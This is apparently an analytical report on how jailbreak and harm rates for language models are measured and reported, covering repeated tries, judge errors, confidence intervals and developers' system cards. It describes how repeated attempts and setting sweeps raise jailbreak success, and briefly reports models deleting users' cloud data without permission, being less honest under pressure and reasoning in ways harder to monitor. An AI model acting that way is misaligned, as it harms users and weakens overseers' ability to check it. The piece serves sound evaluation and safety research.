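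Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. The study reported success on 89% of harmful goals for the team's own method and 31% for a rival method on the same model. Huang's team generated one final response per goal for the rival method. They generated 392 per goal for their own, eight under each of 49 model settings, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore can't show which method is better.

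They also measured how often simply repeating a request works. They took 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods and gave them, unchanged, to the smallest chat version of Llama 2, an older open model. In the original comparison, a single try had succeeded on 31% of the requests. With 50 tries per request, at a setting that makes answers more varied, at least one try succeeded on 83%. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on this model with a similar number of tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But the result shows that a high success rate over many tries is weak evidence of a clever attack.

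Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the exercise with the same model and 50 other harmful requests. One try at each request produced no successes. With 100 tries at each, a language-model judge counted half of the requests as successful. The exact 95% confidence interval for zero successes in 50 tries is 0% to 7.1%, which is correct for the one-try rate but far below the 100-try rate of 50%.

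The number of tries can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. On another older model, Nguyen and colleagues first gave one attack a single response per goal and a second attack up to 25, and the second led 64% to 32%. They then allowed each attack at most five responses, and the first led 66% to 16%. This change also cut the second attack from five separate lines of search to one, so the response limit alone may not explain the reversal.

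Developers benefit from reporting the success rate after few tries, and attack researchers from reporting it after many. One try is a fair model of an ordinary user who gives up after a refusal, while several hundred are closer to what someone with a script would make. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries, which covers both cases.

### Which prompts

A test needs prompts that a model should refuse. The 160 requests in Chu's comparison were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies, and a single try succeeded on 31% to 52% of them, depending on the model. In some categories, including adult content, the share reached 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear violation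 of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90% in that category.

They used the same prompts in their own repetition experiment, so some of the 83% must also come from requests that a model could reasonably answer.

A developer can lower a harm rate by adding easy prompts. Suppose 10 of 200 difficult prompts produce harmful responses. The rate is 5%, with a Wilson interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. If the developer adds 800 routine prompts and none produces a harmful response, the rate falls to 10 in 1,000, or 1%, with an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. The second interval is a reasonable estimate for a service where four in five prompts are routine, but a reviewer worried about the difficult prompts learns almost nothing from it.

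### What counts as harm, and who decides

The standard of harm and the judge that applies it are separate choices, though many tests specify only the judge. A standard that is lenient toward the attacker counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success, while a stricter one counts only responses that help with the harmful goal.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges, using eight attacks, 50 requests and three small open models. The first counted a response as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of refusals. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3, which followed written criteria about whether the response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. The table gives the results for the plain requests to Llama 2 and for one class of attack across all three models.

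| Judge | Plain requests, one try | Plain requests, any of 100 tries | One class of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 100% | 96.0% (144 of 150) |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% | 62.7% (94 of 150) |
| Language model with criteria | 0% | 50% | 2.7% (4 of 150) |

That class of attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. If the 150 cases were independent, the Wilson intervals would be 91.5% to 98.2% under the first judge and 1.0% to 6.7% under the third. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 merely restated the request. Those responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help with the request either.

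The judges also can't be ranked consistently from lenient to strict. For another attack, the classifier found no successes where the language model found 56 in 150. The study doesn't have a human label for each response, so it can't show which judge was wrong in such cases, or whether the two applied different standards. One of the researchers read the answers from the 100-try experiment and, by a personal and informal standard, put the success rate at roughly 42%, much closer to the language model's 50% than to the 100% from checking for refusal phrases.

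Commercial testing has the same problem. Many companies check their models with automated scanners, which send large batches of attacks and report a success rate for each category. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a widely used open-source scanner. They ran 25 attack categories against three models three times, which gave about 23,000 responses, and scored each response with both Garak's own mostly rule-based judges and a language model. The two scores differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in the worst category.

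To find out which judge was better, the researchers had a second language model check the responses in those 22 categories. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and the first language model 89%, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. The second model agreed with one researcher's hand labels on 93% of a set of 200 responses. The researchers used these error rates to put ranges of up to 33 percentage points on either side of the reported success rates. The true shift is often smaller, because a false alarm and a missed success cancel out in the total.

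### How judge errors move the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors against a fixed standard of harm. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If the true rate is p, harmful responses contribute TPR × p to the flagged total and harmless ones contribute FPR × (1 − p), so

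expected rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 5%, and the judge flags 60% of harmful responses and no harmless ones. The expected measured rate is then 3%. With 10,000 attempts and 300 flagged responses, the 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 3.3%, well below the true rate.

False alarms raise the measured rate, and when the true rate is near zero they can account for most of it. If the same judge also flags 2% of harmless responses, a true rate of 5% gives an expected rate of 4.9%, which is nearly correct only because the false alarms offset most of the harmful responses the judge misses. A true rate of 1% gives 2.6% and a true rate of 10% gives 7.8%, so a tenfold difference in true rates appears as a threefold one.

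Comparing two models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful output half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of responses from either. The first system scores 0.46 on average and the second 0.60, as would happen if the judge had a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. With 1,000 attempts on each system, the two confidence intervals wouldn't overlap, and a reader would confidently conclude that the first is safer. Reporting the judge's accuracy on each system doesn't reveal this problem, because the accuracy is the same.

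There is evidence that judges' error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for harmful output, an error they rarely made with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges using 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five attacks. Where half of the responses were harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, one widely used judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses to plain requests and 58% of another's. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes all made the same mistake.

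The audit's title overstates how bad judges are in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. They labelled 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful. We can use these labels to get a good estimate of how often the first judge's flags were correct, but not of how many harmful responses it missed.

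The researchers corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flags that were correct. In one comparison, this moved the attack with the highest rate from first place to last. For single responses, the product equals TPR × p, so the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed harms. A developer who applied it to the example with 60% detection would still report 3%.

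False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors would count 39.5% of goals as successful after 50 tries at each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A judge good enough for a one-try test may therefore be useless for a 100-try test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

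### Correcting the rate and widening the interval

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the observed 3%, a TPR of 60% and an FPR of zero, this formula gives 5%. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator and have long used it for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language-model judges.

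If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the interval would simply stretch with the estimate, from 2.7% to 3.3% into about 4.4% to 5.6%. In practice, the developer estimates the error rates from a calibration set of responses that people have also labelled. Suppose it contains m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses. With n attempts in the main test, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

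[ observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

The first term is the ordinary sampling error. The other two come from uncertainty about false alarms and missed harms. The divisor magnifies all three terms when the judge is poor.

Suppose people labelled 100 harmful responses, of which the judge caught 60, and 500 harmless ones, of which it flagged none. Entering an FPR of zero would make the middle term zero, the same fault that the Wald interval has when a test records no jailbreaks. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary correct and one imaginary incorrect judgement to each group. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly. Their method gives 3.7% to 5.9%, which is more than three times as wide as the original 2.7% to 3.3% and contains the true 5%. Even an unlimited number of attempts would leave about a percentage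 point on each side, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

The formula also shows that, for a well-defended model, human labels are most useful for estimating the FPR, because a small error in it matters far more than an equally small error in the TPR. At a true rate of 5%, the multiplier is 0.90 on false-alarm uncertainty and 0.0025 on missed-harm uncertainty. If the FPR in the example were really 0.7%, which is compatible with no false alarms in 500, the corrected rate would be 3.9% instead of 5%. Estimating the TPR still requires enough labelled harmful responses, which are scarce: at a true rate of 5%, finding 100 in a random sample means labelling about 2,000 responses.

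The developer also chooses which responses to use to calibrate the correction. If the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from last year's model but only 60% from the new one, correcting an observed rate of 3% with the old figure gives 3.3%, when the true rate is 5%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies borrowed error rates using Youden's J, which is TPR − FPR. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Any error from borrowing grows in proportion to 1/J. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for another, correcting both with shared error rates gave a more biased comparison, with worse coverage, than no correction.

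Fiedler then tested two language-model judges on exam answers, where the right answers are known. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models then gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The same algebra applies to judges of harm, but these numbers don't, because they come from tests of accuracy.

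Fiedler found that another estimator, PPI++, was more stable. It starts with the average human label on a sample of the tested model's responses, then adjusts that average by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on the sample. When the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks and the estimate moves closer to the human average. PPI++ needs new human labels for every model, which removes most of the temptation to reuse labels from other models.

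### Settings of the model and the attack

A language model's answers depend on settings the tester controls, such as the amount of randomness and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that updates to claude.ai's system prompt had largely dealt with some child-safety problems. A harm rate measured with that prompt applies to claude.ai, but it may not hold for another company's product that uses the same model with a different prompt.

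The effect of settings also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2 under 49 settings and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as answers became more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and gave others a small chance where they had practically none. In a simplified example, one pair of requests has success chances of 40% and 0%, and another pair has 20% each. Both pairs average 20% on one try. Over 49 independent tries, the average chance of at least one success is 50% for the first pair and almost 100% for the second.

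Most papers report results for only a few of an attack's settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested two families of attack on small open models using 100 harmful prompts, with nine settings for the first attack and 36 for the second. They compared the success rate of the best single setting with the share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeded.

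| Attack family and model | Average over settings | Best single setting | Any tested setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| First, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Second, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Second, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Second, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The gap between the last two columns is 18 to 33 percentage points. For the second attack on Mistral-7B, the same 3,600 responses can be reported as a rate of 16%, 81% or 100%. Maple and colleagues accept that the rate at the best setting is a legitimate measure of an attacker's strength, but object that it doesn't show how unusual that setting is or how many prompts the attacker could break by switching to other settings.

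Part of the gap may come simply from repeated attempts. Trying 36 settings also means trying 36 times, and the study reports no figure for 36 tries at the best setting alone, which would be the fair baseline by Chouldechova's argument. The results are good evidence that testing one setting understates what a persistent attacker can achieve, but weaker evidence that varying the settings matters more than trying repeatedly.

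### Safeguards on or off

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add outer safeguards, such as separate classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs. If 20% of attacks get past the model's own refusals and the classifiers stop 95% of those, 1% get through. The result is also 1% if only 2% get past the model and the classifiers stop half. If an attacker found a way around the classifiers, 20% of attacks would get through the first system and 2% through the second, but a reader who sees only the final 1% can't tell the two systems apart.

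*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score for Claude Fable 5 without its classifiers applies to a version that the public can't use. With the safeguards on, Anthropic's system hands some requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a test partly measures that model. In the Claude Opus 4.6 results, safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Readers need both numbers to see how exposed the model was and how modestly the safeguards helped.

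*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for publishing test results from a model both with and without its safety measures. The "pre-mitigation" model, which has none, refuses nothing, so testing it shows what harm the model could help with if every defence failed. Testing the protected model shows how well the defences work. If a model can't help with weapons but sometimes fails to refuse, more capable successors could be dangerous. A model that can help but reliably refuses may be safe while it runs on the company's own servers, but the developer shouldn't release its weights, the numbers that make up the model, because users could strip out the refusals.

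They tried this on four models of the time, with 39 dangerous chemistry questions. Three complied with 10% to 15% of the questions, and GPT-4o complied with about half. On a related test of chemistry knowledge, scores ranged from about 45% to 75%. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both scored at least 70%, so they had similar knowledge even though GPT-4o's safeguards were much weaker. The sample is small, so a result of 5 in 39 has a Wilson interval of 6% to 27%. The researchers also had no access to unprotected models, so they had to estimate knowledge from multiple-choice questions that rarely triggered a refusal.

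One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the unprotected model can't do harm or that the protected model always refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that measuring both harmful ability and refusal rate helps a developer plan for stronger models and for defences that fail. Their reply is more convincing against the second argument than the first, since no finite test shows that a model always refuses. A more practical objection is that building an unprotected version creates a model worth stealing. They answer that strict access controls can manage this risk, and they would let companies give sensitive details to a government body and publish only a summary.

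Reporting both also requires precise labels. "Without safeguards" can mean a model that has its classifiers switched off but still refuses some requests because of its training, or a model with no refusal training. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests. Such refusals make a model look less capable than it is.

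### How to group kinds of harm

Most safety tests cover several categories of harm, and a headline figure has to combine them. Suppose a test has 900 prompts spread evenly over four common categories, which produce 9 harmful responses, and 100 prompts about weapons, which produce 20. Pooling all the prompts gives a rate of 2.9%, with a Wilson interval of 2.0% to 4.1%. Averaging the five category rates gives 4.8%. The rate for weapons alone is 20%, with an interval of 13% to 29%.

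Pooling suits a test whose prompts match the mix that users send. Equal weights keep a large category from dominating the average, but they make the result depend on how the developer divides the categories. If the developer merged weapons with one of the common categories, the combined category would have about 22 harmful responses in 325 prompts, or 7%, and the table would no longer show the 20% rate for weapons. Splitting the common categories into eight would lower the equal-weight average from 4.8% to 3.1%, even though the responses stayed the same.

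Even a small change in what is averaged affects the reported rate. Nguyen and colleagues' mean success rate under the language-model judge was 26.8% across the eight attacks and 24.7% when they included the plain requests as a ninth row.

### When a definition has to change

Developers often have good reasons to change a definition, and a rule that froze every definition would preserve bad tests. If two successive models each record no jailbreaks in 200 attempts, the test doesn't distinguish between them, and a harder one would be more informative. A company may also improve its policy by deciding that it was wrong to count factual advice about drug safety as harmful. Its measured harm rate will then fall even though the model is the same.

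Comparing harm rates across a policy change can mislead. Suppose last year's model has a harm rate of 8% under the old policy and 4% under the new one, and this year's model has 6% and 3%. A chart that shows 8% for last year and 3% for this year suggests an improvement of five percentage points. The real improvement is two points under the old policy or one under the new.

A developer can avoid this by scoring both models with both the old and new methods. If only the policy or judge is new, the developer can rescore saved responses. New prompts or a different number of tries require new tests of the old model. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that detailed records are often missing, and ran their own experiments because they couldn't answer their questions from existing logs.

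Timing also helps distinguish an honest change from a self-serving one. A developer who adopts a new standard before seeing how the new model scores can't have picked it for the result. If the change comes afterwards, a reader can ask whether the developer would have made it for the same reason if it had raised the rate. Retiring a test is easy to defend on this basis when every recent model scores zero, but much harder when the newest model has just done worse than the last one. In that case, the developer could settle the doubt by publishing the old test's result one more time.

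## What developers and independent testers publish today

By late 2026, many published jailbreak and harm rates came with a sample size, an interval or a clear definition, but few came with all three. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long system cards. The table compares three of them on harmful requests and jailbreaks: OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), and Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different outer safeguards.

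| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Not stated for harm scores or jailbreaks | 1,810 attacks in an outside test; no count in the description of OpenAI's own | Stated for some tests, but not for the main test of harmful requests |
| Interval | None on harm scores | 95% intervals on a fixed set of jailbreaks | ± margins on most harm rates, none on 0% or 100% |
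| Attempt budget | Results shown by number of attempts | Results shown by number of attempts | Up to 400 calls in a cyberattack test |
| Judge's error rates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but experts reviewed transcripts |
| Version tested | Without production safeguards | Mostly without production safeguards | Final version, with and without the claude.ai system prompt |
| Number of earlier runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
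| Tests changed | Merged two categories of harm | Dropped two tests | Replaced one test, revised another |

The number of earlier runs matters most for selection, because without it a reviewer can't correct for reporting only the best of several runs or versions. Anthropic has since released a newer model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Harm scores to three decimals

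GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the largest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI tested them on conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use and reported the share of responses that did not break its policies. It picked cases that earlier models had handled badly and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

OpenAI reports the scores to three decimal places but gives no prompt counts or intervals. For gore, the four earlier models scored 0.800, 0.877, 0.831 and 0.800, and the three new ones 0.708, 0.600 and 0.585. If each prompt counts once, the smallest test set that could produce all seven scores has 65 prompts (52/65 is 0.800 and 46/65 is 0.708). The extremism scores fit a set of 53 in the same way. OpenAI may have used larger sets or averaged several tries, and its hate scores don't fit any small common total. But if the gore set has 65 prompts,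 a single response changes the score by about 0.015, so the third decimal place adds no useful precision.

On that assumption, the harm rate for gore was 20% for GPT-5.5 (Wilson interval 12% to 31%), 29% for Sol (20% to 41%) and 42% for Luna (30% to 54%). If the samples were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and Sol about one time in five, and a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and Luna less than one time in a hundred. The models presumably answered the same prompts, so OpenAI could detect smaller differences by comparing results prompt by prompt, but readers don't have the data to do this.

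OpenAI also estimates harm rates in ordinary use. It takes past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, has Sol write a new final reply, and uses an automatic judge to label the result. It estimates that 0.07% of Sol's replies would contain sexual material that breaks the policy. On the difficult prompts, the figure was 5.2%, so the choice of prompts changed the rate more than seventyfold.

OpenAI used Fisher's exact test to compare Sol with GPT-5.5 on this simulated traffic. The test calculates how often chance would produce a difference this large between two models with the same true rate. OpenAI called a difference significant if that probability was below 10%, instead of the usual 5%, and did not correct for testing many categories. The two significant changes were a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in poor responses on mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. If a developer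 tests ten independent categories in which nothing has changed, a 10% threshold gives up to a 65% chance of at least one false finding.

A loose threshold is reasonable for spotting regressions because it makes the developer more likely to report a harm. Rare harms are also hard to detect. Even at the 10% threshold, a developer needs roughly 185,000 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. But the same threshold also makes it easier to report improvements that are due to chance, so the mental-health result deserves more caution than the rise in sexual content.

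OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with its real traffic. The simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI couldn't check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 before the model's release, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

Another part of the card contains a rare warning about error bars. OpenAI tested whether a monitoring model could detect misbehaviour by reading Sol's written reasoning. In one test, each result for Sol rested on two to five cases of misbehaviour. OpenAI says that when the monitor catches none of them, the bootstrap error bars can be misleadingly small or undefined. Resampling a set of misses can only produce more misses, so the interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does when the observed rate is zero. If a monitor catches none of three cases, the exact upper limit on its detection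 rate is 71%.

### What Anthropic's margins mean

Anthropic reports a margin of error with most of its harm rates but doesn't define it in its chapter on harmful requests. Readers can work out the formula from one test whose size is known. Anthropic gave the model 300 election-related prompts that broke its policy, and 99.67% (±0.66%) of the responses were harmless, or all but one. The 0.66-point margin is about 1.97 times the standard error for one failure in 300, using the normal approximation.

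The margin is therefore a 95% Wald interval, and it runs from 99.0% to 100.3%, though a rate can't exceed 100%. It implies an upper limit of 1.0% on the harm rate. The Wilson interval for the harm rate runs from 0.06% to 1.9%, so its upper limit is nearly twice as high.

When every response is acceptable, Anthropic reports 100% without a margin of error. Fable 5.1 scored 100% in long conversations about child safety on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. In the matching test without the site's system prompt, it scored 84% (±6%), which suggests a sample of about 140 conversations. If the claude.ai test was the same size, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.6%.

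Anthropic's main test of single harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the results are given with margins of error but no count. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% (±0.73%) of the time, compared with 96.94% (±0.21%) for Fable 5. The drop is 2.3 points and the combined margin is about 0.8, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Solving the Wald formula for sample size, using the reported margins, gives about 3,600 independent responses for Fable 5.1, 26,000 for Fable 5, and 28,000 for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, where the margin is only ±0.08%. Anthropic may have collected fewer responses for the first result or calculated its margin differently, and a column of response counts would show which.

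Correlated conversations are a bigger problem in the longer tests. In Anthropic's new test on influence operations, experts wrote 16 scenarios, and a language model simulating the user generated 10 conversations from each. If conversations from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the 160 conversations carry about as much information as 43 independent ones.

The suicide and self-harm test has wide margins even before correcting for correlation between conversations. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% (±14%) of conversations and Mythos 5 in 54% (±14%). Anthropic sensibly calls the two models comparable. The margins match the Wald formula for about 50 independent conversations. If this test also drew ten conversations from each scenario, with the same correlation, the margin would be about ±26 points.

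Some developers publish test counts without margins of error. Anthropic gave its coding agent 61 malicious prompts, ran each one 10 times, and reported refusal rates of 90.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 83.6% for the earlier Opus 5. Treating the 610 attempts as independent gives a Wilson interval of 7.6% to 12.3% for Mythos 5.1's failure rate. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to about 6% to 15%, and the gap between the models falls from 3.5 standard errors to 1.8. A reader who ignored that correlation would be much too sure that the newer model is better.

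### How the companies test jailbreaks

In both cards, OpenAI reports a test in which attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI plots the result against the budget, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

OpenAI says that results at a high budget depend on the judge as well as the model, because the judge's false alarms accumulate. In July it called the results "directional rather than definitive" and said it expected comparisons between models to change as the test improved. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on a test of this kind, but did not repeat the warning.

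The GPT-6 Astra card improves on the July card by adding a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and reporting results with 95% intervals. OpenAI had other models write the prompts and told them to jailbreak GPT models. Half the prompts came from a model that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra's results on that half can't be due to training on that attacker's output.

The comparison with older models is less informative. OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. The same selection effect makes an attack look strong when a researcher keeps only the prompts that worked. In a separate account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI gives refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its cyber jailbreak tests. If those tests used similar prompts, some of the 32.5-point gap comes from how OpenAI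 chose them, and confidence intervals can't measure how much.

Anthropic handled the same problem differently. Both companies measure prompt injection with a benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Gray Swan collects the attacks through public competitions, and models targeted in those competitions tend to do worse because contestants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting results for the targeted models, which let it add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The remaining comparisons are fairer, but readers no longer see the older models' results.

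On this benchmark, OpenAI reports that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks come from competitions held up to April 2026, before Sol came out in July, so contestants probably did not tailor them to either model. This makes the outside comparison better evidence of progress than results on OpenAI's own fixed set.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests without redesign. For GPT-5.6, the search used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of the cybersecurity tasks tested. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that attack's success rate fell to 0%.

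That 0% measures how well OpenAI fixed the attacks it had found, and it is only weak evidence about attacks it hadn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI published this result, along with the institute's expectation that further testing would find similar jailbreaks.

Anthropic's main cyberattack test runs an automated attacker against the protected model. The attacker can make 400 calls, gets a signal when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal, such as encrypting files on a test machine, which avoids much of the uncertainty about what counts as harm.

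Anthropic also published findings from contractors and other outside testers. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses. If the questions were independent, the upper confidence limit on the attacker's success rate for the harmful questions is 3.6%.

### Tests that changed between cards

Both companies warn readers not to compare scores across cards. Policies, judges and prompts change between cards, but the companies rescore earlier models for each new card, so readers can compare scores within a table.

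Anthropic's revision of the cyberattack test is a good example of how to handle such a change. Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, adopted a newer model to detect cheating, and fixed the number of runs at eight per model. It then ran the revised test on three earlier models as well as Fable 5.1, so the comparison no longer depends on the old results. Its new influence-operations test also applies a stricter standard, counting partial help as harmful.

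OpenAI's decision to retire two prompt-injection tests is harder to assess. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says that recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to perfect to distinguish one model from another. The July card supports this for the first test, Connectors, on which the three GPT-5.6 models scored 0.999 to 1.000. On the second, which covers search and function calls, they scored 0.910, 0.946 and 0.897. Sol, which scored 0.910, was still failing 9% of the time two months before OpenAI dropped the test. Astra may well have saturated it, and publishing its score would have shown that.

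Smaller changes also affect what readers can compare. In July, OpenAI merged its harassment and hate categories to remove overlap and renamed its violence category "gore". The renaming didn't change the test, but readers need to know about it to match "gore" scores with earlier "violence" scores.

OpenAI keeps a public, dated list of changes to the GPT-6 Astra card. It corrected scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had set up the original test incorrectly. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reasoned about their graders, saying the chart caused confusion. Readers need a copy of the original card to see what that chart showed.

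In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because most people use those, and capability tests at the highest. This fixed rule leaves less room to pick the setting with the best result, but the published harm rate may not hold for users who choose longer reasoning.

### Results that count against the developer

The companies' cards contain many regressions, which suggests that the companies don't simply publish their best numbers. The table restates some of these regressions as failure rates, so higher figures are worse.

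| Test | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Gore, difficult prompts | GPT-5.5: 20.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 41.5% |
| Severe biology requests | GPT-5.5: 4.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5.7% |
| Overwriting users' data | GPT-5.5: 12% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% |
| Single harmful requests, no system prompt | Fable 5: 3.1% | Fable 5.1: 5.3% |
| Harmful computer tasks | Opus 5: 6.3% | Mythos 5.1: 14.3% |

OpenAI also says that Sol, working as a coding agent, more often took actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra lists among its main points that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models, and that it handled long conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism worse than Mythos 5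 did.

Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, scores on OpenAI's eight categories of difficult prompts rose slightly in four, fell slightly in three and stayed the same in one. Two models of roughly equal safety would produce about this pattern. If a company deleted its unflattering rows, the remaining ones would show mostly improvements.

This is good evidence against the crudest form of cherry-picking. But readers would notice if a category that appears in every card disappeared, so a company has less freedom with established tests than with new ones. Admitting a regression may also do the company little harm. Anthropic could set the 94.67% for the bare model beside 99.53% for claude.ai, where the system prompt recovered most of the loss. OpenAI could describe the gore policy as narrow and point to extra protections for users under 18.

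Readers also can't tell from published regressions how many candidate versions the company tested. If it released the one with the best overall scores, the winner's curse would still affect that version's good results, even if the company reported the bad ones honestly.

### Two independent trackers

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests on 78 model releases. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on each new release and says it publishes every result. Under that policy, developers can't choose which runs to show. Gray Swan also keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them, but this prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

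The tests of chemical and biological safeguards cover 54 models. Gray Swan tries both single messages and longer conversations, and reports the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. Its results for three models from November 2026 are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

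The tracker's front page gives these rates without confidence intervals. The number of attempts determines how much the difference between 1.4% and 2.3% means. If the two models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time with 1,000 independent attempts on each model, and almost never with 10,000.

Gray Swan also runs public contests. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and recorded 157,308 successes, or 2.8% of attempts. Treating the messages as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points. But each person sent more than 1,200 messages on average and could learn from earlier ones. If the outcomes of one person's messages had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be about 0.3 points. Of the 4,508 people, 1,179 (26%) succeeded against at least one model.

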